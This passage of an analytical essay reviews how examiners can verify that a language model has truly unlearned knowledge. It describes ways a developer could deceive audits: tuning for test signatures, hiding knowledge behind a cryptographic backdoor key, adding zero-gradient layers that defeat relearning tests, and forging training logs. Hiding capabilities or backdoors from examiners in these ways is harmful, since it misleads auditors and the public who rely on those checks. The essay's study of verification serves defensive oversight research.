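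Slow relearning thus becomes one more signature that a model can be trained to show once it is part of the loss. A developer can produce it by making the weights hard to train, and experiments by Rosati and colleagues show that the form of the weights alone can affect relearning. To distinguish a never-learned model from one that resists all training, an examiner could also teach the model an unrelated new subject. Only the never-learned model should learn it at the normal speed.

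Even so, resistance to relearning is a better target than fluency, because it stops attackers from restoring the knowledge, whatever the reason it works. A developer who cares only about misuse may be satisfied with a model that resists every practical attack, although this would not show that the model lacks the knowledge.

### No deeper, or shallower

Training for a signature could remove no additional knowledge, or it could leave more knowledge in the model than if it had not been trained for the signature. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) draw the same distinction in general terms in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. Further optimization of the measure is useless for the goal under a *weak* Goodhart's law and harmful under a *strong* one. They prove that which version applies depends on how often the measure and the goal differ by extreme amounts.

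Unlearning research offers good evidence for the weak version of the claim. ELM's fluency loss improved the model's prose but did not erase any more of its biology knowledge. Training models to say "I don't know" changed their answers, but most of the facts could still be read from their internals. Neither result shows that the model would have lost more knowledge without the signature.

To show that, a researcher would have to run unlearning on two copies of the same model, one with a reward for the signature and one without, keep everything else equal, and measure how much of the knowledge an attacker could recover from each. ELM's developers have both models, but the published comparison reports their multiple-choice scores and fluency, which cannot show how much knowledge is stored.

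There is better evidence that *choosing* models by their outputs can favor shallow ones. Lee, Kim and Jo first picked the best NPO model by forgetting, usefulness and a privacy measure based on outputs, and its UDS was 0.62. When they added UDS to the selection score, they picked a more deeply changed candidate, trained at a higher learning rate, with a UDS of 0.82. For training on plausible false answers, the same change raised UDS by only 0.02, so the effect depends on the method.

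A likely reason is that deep changes tend to damage the model. UNDO slowed relearning only after heavy damage and a long repair. A developer who discards every model with clumsy prose or unusual probabilities will probably discard some of those that lost the most knowledge, along with others that are only broken.

### What privacy asks for

Developers can have honest reasons for doing this. Readable sentences serve users better than gibberish, so a company would tune for fluency even if no examiner existed. Privacy is another reason to make an unlearned model look as if nothing had been removed from it.

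When people ask a company to delete their data, the request itself may be sensitive. Someone who can tell that a model has unlearned a certain medical record knows that the record was once in the training data. Privacy researchers therefore test models with *membership inference attacks*, in which an attacker tries to work out from a model's outputs whether a text was part of its training, usually by checking how predictable the model finds it. Lee, Kim and Jo score the result as

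$$s=1-\min\left(\frac{|\text{AUC}_{\text{unlearned}}-\text{AUC}_{\text{never-learned}}|}{\text{AUC}_{\text{never-learned}}},\;1\right)$$

where AUC measures how well the attack separates forget-set texts from texts the model never saw. The best score is 1, which a model gets if the attack works exactly as well on it as on a never-learned model.

The privacy score penalizes forgetting too little or too much. In the ranking by Dorna and colleagues, a model trained to say "I don't know" forgot less than the never-learned model and scored 0.17. A model trained with gradient ascent forgot far more and scored 0.003, because text to which a model assigns an extremely low probability stands out as much as text it has memorized. Kurmanji and colleagues rewound models trained with SCRUB to an earlier checkpoint for the same reason.

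An examiner who wants to verify unlearning looks for the same difference that this score penalizes. If a developer makes an unlearned model's outputs indistinguishable from those of a model that never learned the data, no test based on those outputs can separate the two models. This prevents an attacker from finding out whose data the developer deleted, but it also prevents an examiner from finding out whether the developer removed the data's influence or only hid it.

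The two aims conflict when a method matches the outputs but leaves knowledge in the weights, as happened in the matching experiment with Korean text. They would not conflict if unlearning were exact, because the examiner would have nothing left to find. Lee, Kim and Jo try to reconcile them by defining privacy as the harmonic mean of the output score and UDS, so a model needs both inconspicuous outputs and changed activations to score well. Measuring UDS requires access to the weights of both the original and the unlearned model. A company can give an examiner that access under a confidentiality agreement while outsiders see only the model's answers.

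## What behavioral tests can still establish

An outsider who sees only a model's answers can still establish that it has the knowledge, and a few right answers can be enough, but can't establish with the same certainty that the model lacks it, however many ignorant answers it gives.

A developer might claim that a model never learned a list of invented birthdays, like those Deeb and Roger used as test facts. An examiner can disprove this by finding a prompt that makes the model give the right birthdays of three people on the list, even if many other prompts produce wrong dates. If neither the names nor the prompt hints at the dates, a model that never saw the list would get all three right about once in 49 million (365³) tries.

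The display has to be reliable, because an examiner who tries many prompts and reports only the best one may have found a lucky guess. A good check is whether the same prompt also brings out the birthdays of other people on the list. The answer must come from the weights, not from the prompt, a search tool or an attack that taught the model something new. Such prompts can be easy to find. Yoon and colleagues cite studies in which paraphrases, questions in other languages and jailbreaks recovered content that a model had seemed to forget. Quantization, which stores the weights with less precision to save memory, can also bring it back.

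Ignorant answers are harder to interpret. Let q be the probability that a never-learned model gives a wrong date for a person on the list, and s the same probability for a model with suppressed knowledge. After n wrong dates on independent questions, the odds that the model never learned the list have grown by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{q}{s}\right)^n$$

For the birthdays, q is 364/365. If suppressed models give the right date 10% of the time, s is 0.9, and thirty wrong dates multiply the odds that the model never learned them by about 22. If suppressed models give wrong dates exactly as often as never-learned ones, the factor is 1 no matter how many wrong dates the model gives. So the value of the evidence depends on how suppressed models behave, which the examiner can't learn from this model's answers.

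Behavioral tests can bound how often a model leaks knowledge in ordinary use, without any assumption about suppressed models. If an examiner draws 1,000 prompts at random from the questions that users ask, and none of them brings out the knowledge, the leak rate on such questions is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. This bound is useful for judging a product, but a service that answers a million such questions a day could still leak about 3,000 times a day. The bound also doesn't cover attackers, because they don't choose prompts at random.

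### Withheld tests

A developer can't deliberately tune a model for a test that nobody has revealed. Withholding a test works only if the developer can't change the model after seeing it, which is hard to check from outside. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, propose a cryptographic protocol for this:

1. The examiner announces a measure, such as the model's prediction error, and the range of values that counts as a pass.
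2. The developer sends a commitment to the weights, a short code that reveals nothing about them but in practice fits no other weights.
3. Only then does the examiner choose the test texts.
4. The developer runs the model on these texts, reports the result, and attaches a zero-knowledge proof. The proof convinces the examiner that the committed weights give this result without disclosing the weights.

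Generating the proof for a text of 512 tokens took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for 13 billion parameters. Checking a proof took less than half a second. These times come from benchmarks of the models' main operations, not from complete audits.

The developer learns the measure in step 1, so the protocol keeps the questions secret but not the kind of test. A developer who has trained a model to be unsure about all of virology doesn't need to know which virology questions the examiner will ask. To keep the signature secret, an examiner would also have to choose the measure after the commitment.

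A test also becomes less reliable with repeated attempts, even if the developer never sees the questions. If a suppressed model has a 5% chance of passing, a developer who submits 30 different versions has a 79% chance that at least one passes. An examiner therefore needs a supply of new tests and a limit on retries.

The range in step 1 has a lower end, so an examiner can also reject a model for being *too* ignorant. To set that lower end, the examiner needs several never-learned models of similar size, such as the four filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues trained. Only a few companies could afford such a baseline for the largest models. An examiner could train smaller filtered models and extrapolate, but that would add a guess to the test.

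### Five tests that count as one

Several weak tests can together provide strong evidence if they are independent. Suppose an examiner has five such tests, and a never-learned model is three times as likely to pass each one as a suppressed model. Five passes then multiply the odds that the model never learned the subject by 3⁵ = 243. If the odds were even at the start, the probability rises to 99.6%.

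Now suppose that all five tests respond to a single property, such as low confidence on the subject, so a model passes all five if it has the property and none if it doesn't. Suppose also that some developers have tuned for this property, and that 90% of never-learned models and 30% of suppressed ones have it. Five passes then show only that the model has the property. They multiply the odds that it never learned the subject by 0.9/0.3 = 3, which raises the probability from 50% to 75%.

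Making the tests less perfectly linked hardly helps. If a model with the property passes each test 95% of the time and a model without it 5% of the time, five passes multiply the odds by

$$\frac{0.9\times0.95^5+0.1\times0.05^5}{0.3\times0.95^5+0.7\times0.05^5}\approx3.0$$

A single test of this kind gives a factor of 2.7, and any number of them together can give at most 3. Further passes make the examiner more certain that the model is unconfident, but provide no evidence about why.

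An examiner can look for this problem beforehand by running the tests on models whose knowledge is known to be suppressed. Suppose 30% of these models pass each of five tests. If the tests are independent, only about 0.2% should pass all five. If 30% pass all five, the same models are passing every test, and four of the tests add no information. This check covers only the kinds of suppression in the sample, so a developer's new method could still produce correlated results on tests that had looked independent.

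### Indistinguishability as a game

How hard can it be, in principle, to tell an unlearned model from one that never learned the data? Brimhall, Mathew and colleagues (2025), in *Mirror Mirror on the Wall, Have I Forgotten it All?*, define this with a game borrowed from cryptography. A tester plays against a challenger, who does the unlearning:

1. The tester chooses a dataset. The challenger trains a model on it and gives the tester this original model, along with the training and unlearning methods.
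2. The tester chooses a forget set.
3. The challenger unlearns the forget set from the original model. The challenger also trains a control model from scratch without the forget set.
4. The tester receives both models in random order and guesses which is which.

The unlearning method succeeds if, for every tester with a realistic amount of computing time,

$$\Pr[\text{correct guess}]<\tfrac12+\text{negl}(\lambda)$$

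where λ is a security parameter and negl(λ) is a term that shrinks faster than one over any power of λ. In the white-box version the tester gets the weights of both models, and in the black-box version the tester can only ask them questions.

Brimhall and colleagues reason that if no tester can distinguish the unlearned model from one that never learned the forget set, the unlearning method has deleted all information about that set. This is nearly right for the white-box version, because a tester with the weights could run a relearning test on both models, and a method that defeats every such tester must withstand that test. The conclusion doesn't follow for the black-box version, because two models can give the same answers even if only one has stored the facts.

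#### Losing by being too ignorant

Brimhall and colleagues played the game with four unlearning methods on a small image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, with 128 rounds for each setting. The tester used one of two scores. The first came from a membership inference attack. Unlearned models mostly scored lower on it than the controls, because methods designed to reduce this score had reduced it too far. The second was the KL divergence from the original model's predictions on slightly noisy copies of the forgotten pictures. By this measure, the unlearned models tended to stay closer to the original than the controls did.

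A model can therefore show too little knowledge on one measure and resemble the original too closely on another. The tester guessed correctly more than 60% of the time for every size of forget set, and 100% of the time when the forget set was a whole class of pictures. Someone examining a real language model would probably do worse, because the tester had the original model and the exact forget set.

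#### What the theorems assume

Brimhall and colleagues prove that if training involves chance, no deterministic unlearning method can succeed. The tester has the original model, the forget set and the method, and can run it to get an exact copy of the unlearned model. The control will almost certainly differ from that copy.

A deterministic method that removed every trace of the data would lose to the same tester, so this proof shows how demanding the game is and doesn't measure how much knowledge remains. The researchers suggest that the game could be relaxed by removing access to the original model. That version would be closer to most real audits.

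They also prove that a developer who passes the test by adding noise to every answer ends up with a useless model. With enough noise, no forget set makes a noticeable difference to the answers, so the "unlearning" step can return the original model unchanged and no tester who sees only answers can win. But the tester may choose the entire dataset as the forget set, so the original model's answers must also match those of an untrained model. The proof assumes a tester with a practically unlimited number of questions, and it doesn't cover noise added during training.

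### Knowledge behind a key

Further training often exposes ordinary suppressed knowledge, because nobody designed the suppression to withstand attack. A developer who wanted to deceive an examiner could hide knowledge more securely. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company adds a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key get an application approved by changing a few of its digits.

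The backdoor uses digital signatures. The company can compute a valid signature for any message with its secret key, while the matching public key can only be used to check signatures. The network treats one part of each application as a message and another part, such as the last digits of the amount, as its signature. It checks the signature alongside the ordinary classification, and a valid signature overrides that classification.

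Without the secret key, no efficient procedure can find even one application on which the altered classifier and the original disagree. The proof assumes, as most of cryptography does, that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

The same design could hide a model's knowledge. The model could answer like one that never learned unless the prompt contained a valid signature, and then answer with everything it knows. Goldwasser and colleagues prove their result for classifiers, but the signature check works the same way whatever behavior it triggers. An examiner would never find a prompt that reveals the hidden knowledge, even though such prompts exist, and so couldn't refute the claim that the model lacks it.

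Access to the weights helps only partly. An examiner might notice the signature check there, since it is not hidden, but still could not trigger it. Under stronger assumptions, Goldwasser and colleagues also backdoor two kinds of simple network with one hidden layer so that no efficient test can detect the backdoor from the weights and training data together. The company runs the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. Whether this works for networks trained like today's language models is an open question.

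Further training may not reveal retained knowledge either. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that any network can be rebuilt with one extra layer so that it computes the same function but has a gradient of zero for every loss. Ordinary fine-tuning then never changes the network, so a relearning test would show no recovery even if the model still stored everything it was supposed to forget. Trying to teach the model an unrelated subject would still expose the modification, because the model would fail to learn that too.

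Attackers can also install backdoors by adding poisoned examples to the training data, but these backdoors have weaker protection. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers triggers that a model learns only from the labels on such examples. If a model can learn the trigger rule from these examples, a defender with the model's weights and the same number of labeled examples can rerun the training and learn it too. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker can't install it this way. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the attacker and the defender either both succeeded or both failed.

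Reconstructing a trigger rule is more useful after an incident than in an audit, because it requires examples of prompts that set off the backdoor, and a defender who has those examples already knows the backdoor exists. Kaneko limits the claim to reconstruction and does not address detection.

### Training records

An examiner can instead ask how the developer made the model. In *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue that the weights alone can never prove unlearning, because different datasets can lead to the same weights. They argue that an ordinary training log can't prove it either.

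Their argument depends on averaging. Each training step uses the average gradient g(B) of a batch B of examples. If b is the number of examples in the batch, μ the mean gradient over all data and σ² the total variance for single examples, then

$$\Pr\left[\|g(B)-\mu\|\ge\varepsilon\right]\le\frac{\sigma^2}{b\,\varepsilon^2}$$

With σ² = 1 and ε = 0.1, the bound is 0.1 for batches of 1,000 examples and 0.01 for batches of 10,000. Large batches therefore produce nearly the same step whichever examples they contain.

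A dishonest developer who is asked to delete a record can forge the training log instead, replacing each batch that contained the record with one that produces nearly the same training step. The forged log describes a training run without the record but ends at exactly the same weights. Thudi and colleagues tried this on a small network that recognizes handwritten digits, drawing random batches and keeping the best match. With batches of 1,000, the weights after a forged step differed from those in the original log by only about 10⁻⁶. They conclude that a developer can prove unlearning only by letting others audit the process.

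The argument is strongest for single, ordinary records. Its proof assumes that the replacement examples come from the same distribution as the originals, which is easy to satisfy when replacing one handwritten 7 with another. A developer who has to remove all virology data has no other virology data to substitute. But a batch of mixed web text may contain only one virology paper, and replacing it might change the training step by less than a verifier can detect. The verifier starts each check from the logged weights, so these small errors don't accumulate from one check to the next, even though the model retains what it learns from all those papers. Checking longer stretches of training at once should make the errors easier to detect.

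Later work is more optimistic about catching forgeries. Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, prove that examples able to imitate a given gradient within a tolerance ε are extremely rare. Under some conditions on the model, their share of all possible data shrinks like

$$\varepsilon^{(d-r)/2}$$

where d is the number of dimensions of a data point and r is a smaller number that depends on the model. If ε = 0.01 and d − r = 20, this is 10⁻²⁰. A forger would therefore need very unusual data, which statistical tests on the batches might reveal. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) reports that existing attacks are easy to detect because the forged gradients don't match closely enough.

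Much of this disagreement is about how much error a verifier should tolerate. The same training step gives slightly different results on different hardware, so a verifier has to accept small errors, and a forger can keep a forgery's errors within that allowance.

#### Checking records in practice

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, designed checks for a developer who hands over the data, the code and the weights saved during training. One check uses the fact that a model briefly fits the data it has just seen better than other data. For an example d and saved weights W, they measure

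$$M(d,W)=\mathbb{E}_{d'\in D_v}[\ell(d',W)]-\ell(d,W)$$

where ℓ is the prediction error and $D_v$ is a set of texts kept out of training. M should jump at the point where the log claims that the model trained on d. If it doesn't, the developer may have invented the saved weights or skipped the data. The verifier can also repeat a few stretches of training. To make forgery harder, the developer must commit to the random seed in advance, which fixes the starting weights and the order of the data.

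These checks can require as little as 1.3% of the original computation. Choi and colleagues warn that the checks offer no proof of security and will almost certainly miss a change to only a few examples. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) adds that the protocol doesn't suit reinforcement learning, where nobody knows all the data in advance. It also lists proving that a dataset was not used as a problem for future research.

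Once an examiner trusts the records, sampling can show how much of a subject they contain. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes how a verifier could check properties of the data from a random sample without seeing the data directly. If a share f of the documents is about the subject, a sample of k documents includes at least one of them with probability

$$1-(1-f)^k$$

O'Brien and colleagues' strong filter removed about 8% of the web text. If a developer falsely claimed to have used it, a random sample of 100 training documents would have a 99.98% chance of including at least one that the filter would have removed. But if one document in a million is dangerous, a sample of 10,000 has only a 1% chance of including any. Finding such documents would require searching the full data, and the search would find only those that match the search terms or are flagged by the classifier.

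Cryptographic proofs could remove the need to disclose the data. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, in which a developer commits to a dataset and weights, proves that training on that dataset produced those weights, and later answers an auditor's questions about both. In principle, an auditor could ask how many documents contain terms from a blocklist. But proving each training step is slow. Liang and colleagues cite an earlier system that needs about 15 minutes to prove one step for a modest image classifier, so 10,000 steps would take 104 days. A complete proof must also cover the random numbers, because Goldwasser and colleagues' white-box backdoors tamper only with those.

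*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) distinguishes proofs that a committed model produced an output from proofs about the model's training. An examiner can use the first kind to confirm that answers come from the right model, but not to learn how the model came to give them.

Developers usually disclose far less than any of these checks require. Liang and colleagues note that developers may withhold both data and weights and give the public only a model card (a short document about the model) or access through an online service. A claim in the model card that the developer filtered out a subject is a self-report, which Choi and colleagues warn could be false. O'Brien and colleagues gave much more detail about their research models, including the size of the blocklist, the share of documents it removed and how many target papers it caught. These figures don't prove that the filtering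 took place, but they let a reader judge how little the models should have learned about the subject.

### What each kind of access can support

| Access | What an examiner can conclude | Cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | That the model has the knowledge, if it shows it reliably; how rarely it leaks on a known mix of questions | Many prompts, and never-learned models for comparison | The developer tuned for the test, or a key guards the knowledge |
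| Permission to train the model further | That the model stored facts, if training on some brings back others | Computing time, suitable data and the provider's consent | The weights resist all training, or the model learns the facts anew |
| Weights | The same, plus what the model computes internally and whether it contains masking neurons | Skilled work and confidentiality; often the original model too | A change in an early layer hides stored facts; some planted backdoors escape every efficient test |
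| Verified training records | What the model did and didn't learn from | Disclosure of data and code, or expensive proofs | Small changes slip through, or the developer forges batches |

A model's answers are usually enough to show that it knows something. To support a claim that it doesn't, permission to train the model further is probably the best access to request, because a short round of training can expose knowledge that thousands of questions miss, and a provider can allow it without releasing the weights.

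Only training records give direct evidence of whether a model was ever trained on a subject. Even perfect records show which data were missing but not which abilities the model lacks, because it may infer a good deal from the data it was trained on. Records are also more useful for a model trained on filtered data than for an unlearned one. An unlearned model's records will show that it did learn the subject, but relearning tests are still needed to determine whether unlearning removed that knowledge.

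### Other claims that people check by behavior

The same reasoning applies to other claims about models if someone has optimized the model for the property the test measures and if changing the model's answers is easier than changing what the test is meant to reveal.

Behavioral tests can still support the claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability. If a model straight from pretraining fails a set of hacking exercises, and nobody has trained it to fail, the failure is fairly good evidence that it can't hack, provided the examiner gave it suitable tools and prompts. The same failure is much weaker evidence after training that penalizes successful hacking. In that case, the examiner could fine-tune the model on a few exercises and see whether its skill on different ones returns at once.

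Claims that a model has no hidden trigger are harder to check. A developer who finds a trigger can train the model to behave normally on the prompts that set it off, but the model may learn to ignore only those prompts, so normal behavior on them afterward is weak evidence that the trigger is gone. Even without such training, good behavior on ordinary prompts is weak evidence that no trigger exists, because a trigger can be too rare to come up by chance. If one prompt in a billion contains the trigger, a million random prompts have a 0.1% chance of including it.

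The reasoning mostly doesn't apply to claims that a model *can* do something. A model that correctly multiplies new six-digit numbers can multiply, and training it on multiplication is how it acquired the ability. The main risk is that it has memorized the test, which withheld questions address. Results on withheld questions are therefore much stronger evidence that a model has an ability than that it lacks one.

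This limitation also doesn't apply when the claim is only about behavior. If a company promises that its chatbot replies in French, training the model to do so fulfills the promise, and a test doesn't need to establish anything beyond that behavior. The same goes for a promise that fewer than 0.3% of users' questions bring out some piece of information. The examiner only has to ensure that the test prompts resemble the ones users will send.

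It can be hard to tell whether anyone optimized for a test, because choosing among finished models by their test results is also a form of optimization. An examiner should therefore ask how many versions the developer tested, as well as what the training included.
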